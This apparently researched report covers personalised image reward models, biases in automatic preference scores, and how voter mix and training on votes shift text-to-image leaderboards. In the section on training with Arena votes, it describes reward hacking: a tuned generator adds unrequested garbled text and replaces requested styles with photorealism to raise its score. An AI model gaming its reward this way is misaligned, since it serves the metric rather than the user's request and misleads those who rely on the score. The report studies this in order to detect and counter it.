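| Measure | CLIP | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 51.3% | 65.4% |
| Gap between best-served and worst-served user | 92 points | 92 points |
| Gini coefficient | 0.11 | 0.08 |
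| Kuznets ratio | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Atkinson index, most extreme form | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Training on pooled votes made the model more accurate, and made its accuracy more even across most users, but it did not help the user it predicted worst. An Atkinson index of 0.95 means that PickScore predicted only about 3% of that user's votes, far fewer than random guessing would on pairs with a winner. The user may have had very unusual taste or declared many ties. The errors could also come from a single prompt. Kirstain and colleagues chose test prompts from different users, so all of one person's test votes may concern the same prompt, and one misjudged image that stayed on screen could cause a long run of errors.

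Equal performance across users is not enough, because a model that guesses at random performs equally well for everyone. On a dataset of joke ratings, Gowaikar and colleagues found that one way of rescaling people's scores lowered the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from 0.14 to 0.10 but raised the average squared error from 0.27 to 0.89. Adding personal information doesn't guarantee equality either. On street pictures from Montreal judged by 22 people, a model with a learned list for each user was only 50.2% accurate, and its accuracy was no more even across users than that of the alternatives. Developers should therefore report average accuracy alongside accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users, counting only people with votes on many prompts.

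### How many votes a person must give

The image tool Midjourney asks users for 40 ratings before it creates a personal profile. The company says the profile should be fairly stable by 200 ratings and that users will still notice an improvement at 2,000. These are a company's claims about its own product, but they suggest that real taste takes more votes to learn than the 10 or 20 in *PAL*.

The choice of images matters as much as the number of votes. Suppose a developer uses the majority of a person's nine votes to tell which of two tastes they have. If the images in each pair differ clearly in style, and the person chooses according to their taste 80% of the time, the majority will be right 98% of the time. If the images are so alike that the person chooses according to their taste only 60% of the time, the majority will be right 73% of the time. An introductory quiz should therefore use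 well-made images in clearly different styles.

Having little data about a person is riskier when a developer uses their personal score to make images, because a generator that optimises a score will exploit its mistakes. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on personalised language models, warns that this can be worse when the score comes from limited, narrow feedback. If Ana happened to pick three pictures with purple backgrounds, a strong optimiser could turn everything purple. Stopping the optimisation early and keeping the personal score close to the shared one both reduce this risk.

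### Privacy, flattery and isolation

*Personalize at Test Time* warns that both a user's history and the learned weights may reveal sensitive information. Someone's choices might suggest their religion or sexuality, for example. Fifty weights take up little space, so a developer could store them on the user's own device and delete the original votes. Developers also have little reason to collect age and gender for this purpose, because these details added little to Maerten and colleagues' predictions.

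Research on language models suggests that personalization can encourage flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that models wrongly agreed with users more often when given a profile matching the user's views, although its users were synthetic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked stored profiles to more agreement, though not in GPT 5.1. The paper argues that a model can adapt to someone without simply agreeing with them.

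Making Ana a moody panda is not flattery, because she asked for a picture and there is no fact to get wrong. Flattery is a greater risk if she uploads her own drawing and asks whether it is good. A personal reward model may score it highly just because it resembles what she already likes. The tool should tell her that the score predicts her taste, and show her other people's reactions separately.

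Isolation is a more likely problem for image tools. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that personalised language models narrow the information people see. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) suggests that such models could form an echo chamber around each user. With images, users' votes could cause this. If Ana sees only moody pandas, all her later votes will compare one moody panda with another, and the model will never learn that she has started to like brighter pictures. A tool that shows four images could reserve one for a style outside her profile. She would see one fewer image in her usual style, but the model could learn from her votes that her taste had changed.

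### When to personalise

A developer should personalise only what the prompt leaves open and people judge by taste, and only when a personal model predicts choices better than a shared one. For the panda, that gives the following division:

| Part of the image | What should decide it |
|---|---|
| A third arm | A shared check for errors |
| Flasks, if the prompt asks for them | The prompt |
| Content that could endanger someone | A shared safety rule |
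| Lighting, if the prompt does not mention it | The user's taste, once there are enough votes |

The shared safety rule must apply after personalisation, or a user could train the model to give harmful pictures high scores. For this reason, *One Adapts to Any* suggests combining personal rewards with a shared safety model.

A developer can find out how many votes a personal model needs by training it and a shared model on the same votes, then testing both on prompts that neither has seen. The comparison needs to pool many users with similar numbers of votes, because one person's results are too noisy. With 50 test votes from one person, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a seven-point improvement could easily be luck.

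The change from shared to personal taste can also be gradual. If a user has given n votes, the developer could use

score = shared score + n / (n + c) × personal adjustment

The constant c sets how quickly the personal adjustment grows as a person votes, and the developer should choose the value that best predicts held-out votes. If c is 50, the adjustment has 17% of its full strength after ten votes, 44% after 40 and 80% after 200. Someone who hasn't voted gets the shared score, and the tool can show them a varied grid, which gives them a choice of images immediately and collects votes for the personal adjustment.

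## Checking automatic preference scores

Users who have not voted get the shared score, and so does every generator in a benchmark such as the one Ma and colleagues published with HPSv3. A benchmark uses a reward model to measure generators, so the score needs to be valid, meaning that it measures what people take it to measure. A reward model can predict votes well and still give invalid scores. Suppose the best generators in its training data happened to produce pandas in warm light. A model that rewards warm light would predict most of the votes, but it would also overrate a bad generator that gives every image an orange tint.

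Agreement with people can hide such problems. For *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, more than 40 AI researchers rated pairs of images on six qualities and overall. Their overall ratings correlated about equally well with those of HPSv2 (0.40) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.41), a general-purpose model from 2024. But Claude's overall ratings depended heavily on whether the requested objects were present, while the researchers' hardly did. Newer models may weigh these qualities differently. The human result matters more here, because overall choices like these give a reward model little training signal for detecting missing flasks.

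A controlled test is more informative. The tester changes only one property of an image and checks whether the score changes. Whether it should change depends on what the score is for. Making a face prettier should raise a score that predicts clicks, but not one that measures technical quality.

### Prompts that ask for ugly pictures

Guo and colleagues argue that instructions should come before general taste, and they tested what reward models do when the two conflict. They took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for a few qualities that annotation guidelines usually count as bad, such as poor lighting or missing detail. Each image generator then made one image from each version of the caption. One rewritten prompt asked for a barely visible red bus in a dark street, evoking loneliness. The reward model HPSv3 scored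 the image that fitted this prompt at 11.89, lower than the 14.56 it gave an ordinary picture of the bus.

The table shows how often each scorer preferred the image that fitted the unusual prompt. CLIP-L and BLIP-L match images with text and were not trained on preferences.

| Scorer | Chose the image that fitted the prompt |
|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| MPS | 71% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
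| Original Human Preference Score | 84% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| CLIP-L | 91% |
| BLIP-L | 97% |

Each new version of the Human Preference Score did worse than the last, and HPSv3 did worse than random guessing. PickScore did much better, so training on human preferences does not always cause this failure.

The correct answers came from Qwen3-VL, the same language model that rewrote the prompts. Its choices agreed well with people's (a weighted kappa of 0.80), and Guo and colleagues left out pairs it rated as ties. A second language model, GPT-5-Chat, matched the correct answers 85% of the time, counting GPT-5-Chat's ties as choices of the ordinary image. PickScore matched them about as often as GPT-5-Chat did, so there is little evidence that PickScore failed.

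The high results for CLIP-L and BLIP-L are also less informative than they look. Guo and colleagues also report each scorer's F1, which gives no credit for correctly choosing the ordinary image. For most scorers, F1 and accuracy together imply that the unusual image was the right answer in roughly 90% of pairs or more. A scorer that favored murky pictures regardless of the prompt would do about as well as CLIP-L.

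A tester can rule this out by scoring both images under both prompts. The scores below are invented.

| Prompt | Polished panda | Murky panda | Polished panda's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A panda bear as a mad scientist" | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| The same, "in murky, blurred shadow" | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Asking for a murky image cuts the polished panda's lead from 6 points to 2, so this scorer does respond to the prompt. The average lead of 4 points is the scorer's default bias toward polish, and the prompt moves the lead by 2 points in either direction. The scorer will score the correct image higher under both prompts only if the prompt's effect is larger than this bias. Guo and colleagues collected all four scores for each pair, so their data could separate the two effects, but the accuracy figures use only the unusual prompts.

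### Generators tuned on the scores

Guo and colleagues then checked whether generators trained for high scores also resist unusual requests. They scored the generators' images with HPSv3 against the original caption, so a low score for the unconventional image means the generator moved away from conventional beauty.

| Generator | Score of the unconventional image | Drop from the ordinary image |
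|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux (FLUX.1 [dev] tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP) | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| The same model tuned on PickScore | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| SDXL | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Playground v2.5 (SDXL tuned for aesthetics) | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Nano Banana | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux is the clearest case. In about 64% of attempts, its unconventional image fitted the unusual prompt no better than its ordinary one. Tuning on PickScore also made images more conventional, but it did not significantly reduce how often the generator produced the better-fitting image (p = 0.57). Playground's images dropped as much as SDXL's, so its higher scores may partly reflect better pictures in general. However, it followed the unusual prompts significantly less often.

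FLUX.1 Krea did better than the other FLUX models even though Krea had trained it towards the company's own taste. Guo and colleagues suggest that this taste may have been less general, or the tuning lighter. The model also started from a rawer version of FLUX, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these mattered.

### Low scores for real paintings

Guo and colleagues also scored real art. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, which is 2.3 standard deviations below the average for Nano Banana's images for the ordinary captions (mean 12.1, standard deviation 2.98). Across about 10,000 artworks, some reward models scored the art lower than images from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

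Most reward models learned from AI-generated images, and HPSv3 from AI-generated images and photographs, so they weren't built to judge paintings. Low scores for paintings therefore don't by themselves show that the models are biased against them. Guo and colleagues reply that people often ask generators for historical styles, and that a generator trained on these scores will learn to avoid those styles whatever the reason for the low scores. This is a good reason not to train on the scores when users want paintings, but it doesn't show how the same models would rank two generated images in Munch's style, which a tester could measure directly.

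### Forty changes to a face

Mannering and colleagues had found that people rank attractive faces higher even when told to judge fidelity, so they checked whether reward models had learned the same preference. They used an image-editing network to alter 100 photographs of celebrities, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, such as blond hair or a double chin. They made four edits of random strength per attribute for each photograph, which produced 16,000 images. They gave every image the caption "a photo of a face" and measured how closely the models' scores followed the strength of each edit.

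"Attractive" was the attribute most strongly correlated with scores from four of the five preference models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49, tied with "pointy nose"). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30). It was not among the top five attributes for CLIP or the LAION aesthetic predictor, which were not trained on the kind of comparisons used for the five preference models. More detailed captions usually weakened the correlation with "attractive", but eliminated it only for ImageReward.

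The editing network may have changed more than attractiveness. If its training data contained more attractive faces, it could also have drawn them more cleanly. Mannering and colleagues therefore repeated the test on unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five trained partly on real photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in each of two collections, which means attractiveness accounts for a modest share of the variation in scores, about 12%. Some of that correlation could come from lighting, which may be better in photographs of attractive people. Neither test is conclusive, but they have different weaknesses and both suggest that the scores favor attractive faces.

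They also tested how optimizing for the score changes the images. They prompted each generator for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise over 20 steps to increase the HPSv2.1 score. A separate network, trained on people's labels, then rated attractiveness from 0 to 1. The average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. Optimizing for the score made the images match the prompt less, when it should have made them match it more.

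In a smaller run of 300 images from PixArt-α, 61 faces also changed from male to female and three from female to male, according to an automatic classifier. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. When Mannering and colleagues trained a different face generator on PickScore, many faces that weren't white became white.

### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues propose a correction for prompts that don't mention attractiveness. If S is the original score and A is the face's predicted attractiveness, the new score is

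S + β₀ × A + β₁

A computer chooses β₀ and β₁ to keep the new scores close to the old ones while making them carry as little information as possible about A. Suppose β₀ is −2, β₁ is 1.2, and two faces both score 10. The face with an attractiveness of 0.9 drops to 9.4, and the one with 0.3 rises to 10.6.

They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000 from each. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all the combinations they tried, correlations of 0.07 to 0.35 fell to between −0.01 and 0.11. But the same network supplied A for both the correction and the test, so any mistakes it makes about attractiveness remain in the scores. They also didn't check whether the corrected scores match people's judgements of technical quality better.

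The correction as they fitted it would not fix a benchmark either. It leaves each generator's average score almost unchanged, because shifting the average would move the new scores further from the old ones without removing any information about A. A generator that makes only beautiful faces would therefore keep its inflated average. To remove this advantage, a benchmark would have to fit one correction to images from all the generators together.

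### What the LAION predictor lets through

The LAION aesthetic predictor filters training images, so its errors can affect a generator before anyone collects preference votes. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined which images the predictor selects from three large collections. In a set of about 1.2 billion web images, about 625,000 scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. Images whose captions mentioned women passed more often than chance would predict, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often.

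This shows what the filter does, but not why. Images whose captions mention women may more often be portraits, for example, and the predictor may be responding to that. To test for a preference about gender, a researcher would have to compare images that differ in gender and little else.

Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments covering Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Taylor and colleagues describe this as an imperial gaze, which judges art by white, Western tastes. But Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department, and no medieval art or armour reached 6.5. A preference for flat pictures over photographs of objects would explain much of this pattern,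 and they accept that it may have contributed.

The third collection, WikiArt, consists of 81,444 mostly modern Western works, so it avoids some of this problem. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 scored at least 6.5. Only one of Picasso's 762 works did, and none of Dalí's 479 or of the 4,968 abstract paintings. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism". That may be too narrow, because Impressionist paintings had a slightly higher median than Realist ones, and the museum's European paintings had a higher median than its photographs. Describing it as a measure of recognisable scenes and people fits the results better. Either way, a developer who filters with this score selects a type of picture as well as removing bad ones.

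### Lightening and darkening skin

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, ran a more tightly controlled test of whether four scorers prefer lighter or darker skin. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in 210 photographs of real faces in small steps, changing nothing else, and made the same edits to 54 faces generated by SDXL for comparison.

A scorer biased toward light skin should give a face a higher score when its skin is lightened and a lower score when it is darkened, while a scorer that penalizes editing should give a lower score in both cases. On real faces, scores from the LAION predictor and PickScore fell in both cases. The LAION predictor also had a slight bias toward lighter skin, less than half the size of its general penalty for edits.

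On the SDXL faces, the LAION predictor instead seemed strongly biased towards darker skin. Choosing the highest-scoring of four versions shifted skin colour about one step darker on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. This shift disappeared on real faces. Xu attributes the synthetic result to other differences that SDXL introduces when it generates different skin tones. A researcher who tested only generated faces would have reported a strong bias in the wrong direction.

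To test whether the scorers' penalty for edited skin was specific to skin, Xu made the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. For the LAION predictor, the penalty was 0.81 times as large as for skin (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.19). For PickScore, it was 1.22 times as large (0.91 to 1.62). Both intervals are wide and include 1, so the results provide no evidence that the scorers treat skin differently.

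"Fidelity preference" is still too broad a term for what the four scorers measure. The LAION predictor penalised all four kinds of edit, including blur and colour changes. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs. ImageReward clearly penalised only blur, and HPSv2 penalised none of the four. PickScore's higher scores for blur may have helped it in the test by Guo and colleagues, where some prompts asked for blurred pictures. This is another reason to score both images under both prompts.

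### Whether the audits conflict

The title of Xu's paper seems to contradict *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), an audit that found demographic preferences. In that audit, HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest, and when a generator optimised its images for either score, varied faces became White. Optimising for PickScore raised the rate of sexualised images by 19% for female subjects and 7% for male subjects.

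*Bias at the End of the Score* compared images of people from different groups, who also differ in hair and facial features, while Xu changed only the lightness of one person's skin. Xu states that the results neither confirm nor refute the findings about groups. Both audits could be right about the same scorer, since it could score a White man's photograph higher than a Black man's and still lower both scores when someone changes the skin's lightness.

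One of Xu's findings even fits a preference for lighter skin. When HPSv2 chose among four versions of a real photograph, its picks were 4.3 degrees lighter on the skin-tone scale than random picks, although its scores barely differed between versions. Small differences matter more when a developer keeps only the highest-scoring image. Suppose half the candidates show lighter skin and score a fifth of a standard deviation higher on average. If scores are normally distributed, the top image out of four will show lighter skin about 57% of the time, and the top image out of 100 about 63%.

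Xu also tested whether seven ethnic groups differed in how strongly each scorer penalised edits or favoured lighter or darker skin. Only HPSv2 showed differences that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and they were tiny. With 30 photographs per group, the test could easily have missed moderate differences in the other scorers.

The skin test also doesn't undermine the findings about attractive faces. If a scorer penalised edits equally in both directions, its scores would have no overall correlation with the strength of the edit, so a penalty for editing can't explain a correlation of 0.68. But Xu's warning about synthetic faces applies to the 16,000 edited images, so the weaker result from unedited photographs matters more than its size suggests.

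The two audits partly support each other on the LAION predictor. Taylor and colleagues found that it favours realistic pictures, and Xu found that it penalises small departures from a real photograph. But the skin test used no captions or artworks, so it can't confirm or challenge what Taylor and colleagues found about gender and culture.

### Tracing a bias to its source

A developer who finds a bias in an automatic preference score needs to know where it came from. New annotators will help if the original annotators introduced the bias, but not if it came from the images they saw or from the score's underlying network.

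*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that preference labels can cause a bias. The researchers generated pictures of men and women doing the same things and scored them against prompts that said only "person". CLIP scored women 0.07 standard deviations higher than men. HPSv2.0, which was built by training CLIP on HPD v2, scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher. PickScore, which was built from CLIP and Pick-a-Pic, scored women 0.12 standard deviations higher.

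The human choices in the two datasets leaned the same way as the automatic scores, but only weakly. In pairs with one image of a man and one of a woman, HPD v2's annotators preferred men for 18 of 26 activities, and Pick-a-Pic's users preferred women for 11 of 18. If each activity were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as Pick-a-Pic's would occur 48% of the time, and one at least as uneven as HPD v2's would occur 8% of the time. The images in a pair could also differ in quality, so these counts alone don't show what annotators thought of men and women.

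Cai and colleagues therefore made 2.94 million pairs of images showing the same activity and ethnicity but different genders. In one copy of the data they always labelled the man as better, and in the other copy the woman. Reward models trained on the two copies scored men higher by 1.53 standard deviations and women higher by 0.74, respectively. The images and the starting network were the same, so only the labels could have caused the difference.

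The bias then passed to a video generator. Before tuning, about 90% of the people it showed were men. Tuning with the first reward model raised this to 98%, and tuning with the second lowered it to 65%. The experiment shows how preference labels can affect a generator's output, but it doesn't measure what real annotators prefer, because a computer assigned the labels.

The user study and the weaker links between attractiveness and score in CLIP and ImageReward both suggest that the attractiveness effect comes from annotators. But if better generators also produce more attractive faces, a reward model could learn to treat attractiveness as a sign of quality even from annotators who ignored it.

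The source of the LAION predictor's preferences is harder to identify. Taylor and colleagues traced its training data to three sources, and about 60% of the images were photographs from an English-language competition site. Photographers also rated the images there, so a preference for realism could have come from the images, the raters or both. Another 34% were AI images rated by 294 enthusiasts, of whom the 50 most active supplied 87.4% of the ratings. The remaining 6% of the images came from 18 volunteers.

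Some of the LAION predictor's problems come from design choices. On the competition site, people judged how good a photograph was for a particular theme, and photographs for themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. The predictor treats marks from different themes as comparable, so it could learn that frightening pictures are ugly even if every voter was judging them only against other frightening pictures. The original dataset kept the full spread of votes, and its makers had noticed that voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs, but the predictor learned only the averages. Taylor and colleagues found that LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose the network by looking at its results and gave the three datasets equal weight because this best suited his "subjective taste".

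HPSv3's failure on unusual prompts could have several causes. The agreement filter and the aesthetic filter may each have removed examples it needed from its training data, but nobody has retrained it without these filters. Experiments that change one factor at a time could help separate the causes. Collecting new labels for the same images would test the effect of the annotators, giving the same annotators more varied images would test the image selection, and training a different network on the same data would test the model design.

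### Tests to run before trusting a score

Most of these tests need no new votes, although people should check that each edit changed only what it was meant to change.

| Test | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|
| Score a polished and a murky image under a prompt for each | The scorer's default taste outweighs the prompt, so it can't fairly grade unusual requests |
| Change one irrelevant attribute in both directions, then make an equally large change elsewhere in the image | If the score follows the attribute in one direction, the scorer favours it. If every edit lowers the score, the scorer dislikes editing |
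| Repeat the test on real photographs | A result that appears only on generated images may come from the generator |
| Add an obvious fault, such as blur or a third arm | If the score rises, a generator can improve its score by making worse pictures |
| Run the same tests on the network before preference training | A bias already present there will probably survive a change of annotators |
| Keep the best of 100 images for many neutral prompts, and compare the people shown with a random selection | A bias too small to notice in single scores changes who appears in the results |
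| Score paintings or other images unlike the training data | The scores can't be used to compare such images, whatever their quality |

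## Checking leaderboards built on human votes

A leaderboard built on human votes avoids the errors of an automatic score because people judge the images directly. But the ranking still depends on who votes, which prompts are used and what question the voters answer.

### Who votes, and on which prompts

Arena's visitors write their own prompts, and its *How It Works* instructs them to decide which answer "best fits your needs". The *FAQ* describes the voters as a diverse global community of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no figures for country, age or occupation. Anyone can vote as often as they like. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across images, text and other formats.

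The pool also changes over time. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site updated the score of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to reflect its "full user base", which suggests that the earlier score came from only some of its users. In October it began counting votes on images made in Agent Mode, although visitors can filter for these.

Artificial Analysis also started with public votes, and in 2024 it gave visitors a personal ranking of the models once they had voted 30 times. It now relies on "validated private evaluators", whom it screens before they vote. It doesn't say what it screens for or publish the evaluators' demographics. If it screens for agreement, it can exclude careful people with unusual tastes.

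| | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Anyone who visits | Private evaluators whom the company has screened |
| Prompts | Written by the voters | Written in English to cover ten uses and nine abilities |
| Question | Which answer best fits your needs? | Which image do you prefer? Hints point out what to look at |
| Information about voters | A general description | None beyond the screening |

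Leaderboards differ in their prompts as well as their voters. When Arena analysed more than four million prompts, about 43% asked for photorealistic or cinematic images and about 10% for 3D images. Artificial Analysis gives each use equal weight, so architecture counts as much as consumer pictures such as book covers. Arena's mix reflects what its visitors request, while Artificial Analysis covers rare tasks better. Neither mix will necessarily match what a particular company's customers ask for.

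Arena also publishes rankings by type of prompt. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall but 6th for portraits. The portrait ranking helps someone who mainly makes portraits, but it doesn't show whether different people prefer different portraits.

Both companies remove some prompts. Arena filtered out about 15%, including requests for videos and a text-only CV, which nobody could judge fairly as images. Artificial Analysis uses a riskier rule, flagging prompts each month if the model with the higher overall rating wins at a rate statistically no different from chance. Many of these are probably prompts that all models handle equally well. But suppose half the evaluators pick the higher-rated model 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time. It would win 50% of the votes, and the company would flag the prompt even though nearly everyone has a clear preference. Removing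 such prompts makes the remaining votes agree better with the existing ranking.

### How the mix of voters changes the winner

Suppose image model X wins 70% of votes against model Y in group 1 and 40% in group 2. If group 1 casts 80% of the votes, X wins 64% overall (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40%), which puts it about 100 Elo points ahead. If group 1 casts only 20%, X wins 46% and falls about 28 points behind.

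| Group 1's share of votes | X's overall win rate | X's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 100 |
| 50% | 55% | 35 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 46% | −28 |

Nobody's taste differs between the rows, and neither model's images do. X leads whenever group 1 casts more than a third of the votes.

Collecting more votes from the same mix of voters would not help. With 10,000 independent votes and the 80/20 mix, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way. That margin covers chance but not the choice of voters, which changes the result by 128 points between the first and last rows. The margins published by Artificial Analysis are mostly between 7 and 13 points, and the company acknowledges that they may be slightly too narrow because they treat every vote as independent. But if each evaluator cast 50 votes involving a model, and votes by the same person had a correlation of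 just 0.05, a margin of 9 points should be about 17.

The mix of voters matters less when groups mostly agree. If X won 58% of votes against Y in group 1 and 52% in group 2, its lead would vary between 14 and 56 rating points depending on each group's share of the votes, but Y would never overtake it. The mix could still change X's rank if other models' ratings fell within that range.

### How far real rankings move

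The table compares the two leaderboards using models that appear on both. It shows each model's lead in score over FLUX.2 [dev]. The Arena scores are those Ban and colleagues list for 4 September 2026, and the Artificial Analysis scores come from the late September edition of its *Text to Image Leaderboard*.

| Model | Lead on Arena | Lead on Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 128 | 124 |
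| Nano Banana Pro | 99 | 100 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 125 | 79 |
| Ideogram 4.0 Quality | 71 | 11 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 18 | −56, or −15 on Tencent Cloud |

The leaderboards agree closely on Google's two Nano Banana models but not on Ideogram. Ideogram's lead over FLUX.2 [dev] corresponds to a 60% win rate on Arena and 52% on Artificial Analysis. Arena's margins of error for the two models, 14 and 4 points, are too small to explain the difference. It could come from the voters, the prompts, the hints or the settings used to run the models. Artificial Analysis lists two versions of HunyuanImage 3.0 that are 41 points apart, which shows how much settings might matter.

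Rankings on the same site can also change a lot. In June 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* still used public votes, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was third, level with GPT Image 1.5. By late September it was 28th. New models explain part of the fall, but HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was also 85 points behind GPT Image 1.5, so its predicted win rate against that model had dropped from 50% to 38%. Artificial Analysis had changed its voters, prompts and statistical method in the meantime, and the published ratings don't show how much each change contributed.

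Rapidata, a company that sells human annotation, argues that recruiting voters from around the world guards against bias. A worldwide pool is better than a few dozen contractors in one city for learning what the world likes, but it doesn't remove bias. Its votes still produce one average, which suits only a product whose users have the same mix of tastes as the pool. It also can't correct a bias that most people share. Since Rapidata profits when customers believe its claim, they should ask it for results by country, which a worldwide pool makes possible and which would be more useful than another global average.

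### A simulated leaderboard of faces

The preference for attractive faces is a shared one that a wider pool of voters might not correct. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings of faces to simulate a leaderboard with two competitors, real photographs and AI-generated faces. From each set of four images, they took the real face that the participant found less attractive and the generated face the participant found more attractive. Both competitors started with 1,500 Elo points. The researchers ran the matches in random order, repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the final ratings. They then reversed the selection, using the more attractive real face and the less attractive generated one.

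| Selection | Average attractiveness out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real faces against more attractive generated ones | 34.1 for real, 67.9 for generated | Generated faces lead by about 124 points |
| More attractive real faces against less attractive generated ones | 63.5 for real, 53.7 for generated | Real faces lead by about 12 points |

A 124-point lead corresponds to winning about 67% of the votes, and a 12-point lead to about 52%. Participants told to judge fidelity gave the generated faces a lead of 117 points, compared with 131 from those told to judge by aesthetic preference, so the large lead was not just a result of asking people about beauty.

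The gap in attractiveness was more than three times as large in the first selection as in the second, so the two results are not symmetrical. When Mannering and colleagues varied the gap, the more attractive side tended to do better, but the results were uneven because some gaps had few pairs.

The simulation makes the ratings look more precise than they are. Each has a standard error of only 0.6 points, but this measures only how much the random order of matches affected the average. Repeating the simulation 10,000 times doesn't add participants. The 47 participants ranked 20 sets each, which gives at most 940 comparisons. Even if these were all independent, the 95% margin on each lead would be more than 20 points. The generated faces' lead is well outside that margin, but the real faces' 12-point lead could easily be chance.

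Mannering and colleagues also chose the pairs to differ in attractiveness, and they describe the result as a potential vulnerability, not a measurement of existing leaderboards. Most prompts on a real leaderboard don't ask for a close-up of a face. If one matchup in ten does, and a model wins 67% of those because its faces are prettier but only half of the rest, it would gain about 12 Elo points. This small advantage could still change the order of models near the top, where gaps are sometimes smaller.

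### Training on the votes that decide the ranking

Developers can also raise a model's rating by learning what a leaderboard's voters like. Critics of Arena's text leaderboard claimed that training on its data could improve performance by 112%. Arena replied that the experiment behind this figure used Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark.

For images, Ban and colleagues ran a direct test on Arena's live leaderboard by training generators on its votes and then entering them in the ranking. FLUX.2 [dev] gained 69 points. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 and overtook every other open model on the leaderboard at the time.

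The votes alone were not enough, so Ban and colleagues also compared each trained generator with its original version, using two language models as judges. The additional checks in the table reward images that contain what the prompt asks for and, when the prompt is strict, penalise unrequested additions.

| Generator and training reward | Win rate, judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, judged by GPT-5.4 |
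|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev], Arena votes only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2 [dev], with additional checks | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Ideogram 4, Arena votes only | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Ideogram 4, with additional checks | 55.3% | 62.3% |

Training had damaged the generator's ability to write text, so both Ideogram 4 versions also had a separate reward for correct lettering. Without the checks, training on Arena voters' preferences made Ideogram 4 much worse by both judges' standards.

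Even the improved FLUX.2 [dev] had learned to exploit the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. Ban and colleagues examined 205 of its failures and found two recurring patterns. It added unrequested, garbled text, such as meaningless words on a napkin, and it replaced requested styles with photorealism. For example, a prompt for a storybook illustration in the style of the Swedish author Elsa Beskow produced something closer to a photograph. The large share of photorealistic prompts on Arena may have led the reward model to score realistic images higher, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

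In response, they added automatic detectors for both faults. When a detector finds a fault, it cancels any positive reward the image earned for being likeable. Images without the fault get no bonus, so the generator can't raise its score just by passing the detectors' checks. A version that gave a bonus won 52.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini, against 63.5% for the version that only cancelled rewards. They made the final FLUX.2 [dev] by averaging the weights of two generators, one trained with the detectors and one without.

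The gain does not seem to come only from matching the tastes of Arena's voters. GPT-5.4 preferred the final version in 57.2% of comparisons, close to the 60% predicted by that version's Arena rating. But people who don't use Arena might have different tastes, and a language model can't stand in for them. A better test would be to show them images from the old and new versions. It should include prompts in several languages, because Ban and colleagues removed non-English prompts before training the generators.

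A company can also fit its model to the tastes of Arena's voters without training on their votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows developers to test several unreleased versions privately, each with at least 1,000 votes. If a company tested ten equally good versions this way, the luckiest would typically score about 17 points too high. Arena deals with this luck by marking the released model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. But the new votes come from the same community, so nobody can tell from them whether the company picked the version that best suited that community's taste.

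### One look for every user

A high rating also doesn't show whether a generator can serve people with different tastes. Of the 100 people in the earlier example, 60 prefer the moody panda and 40 prefer the one with flasks. Generator S always makes the moody panda, while generator V makes each kind half the time. When both make a moody panda, they split the votes equally. When V makes one with flasks, S wins 60% of the votes. Overall, S wins 55% of the votes and is rated about 35 points above V.

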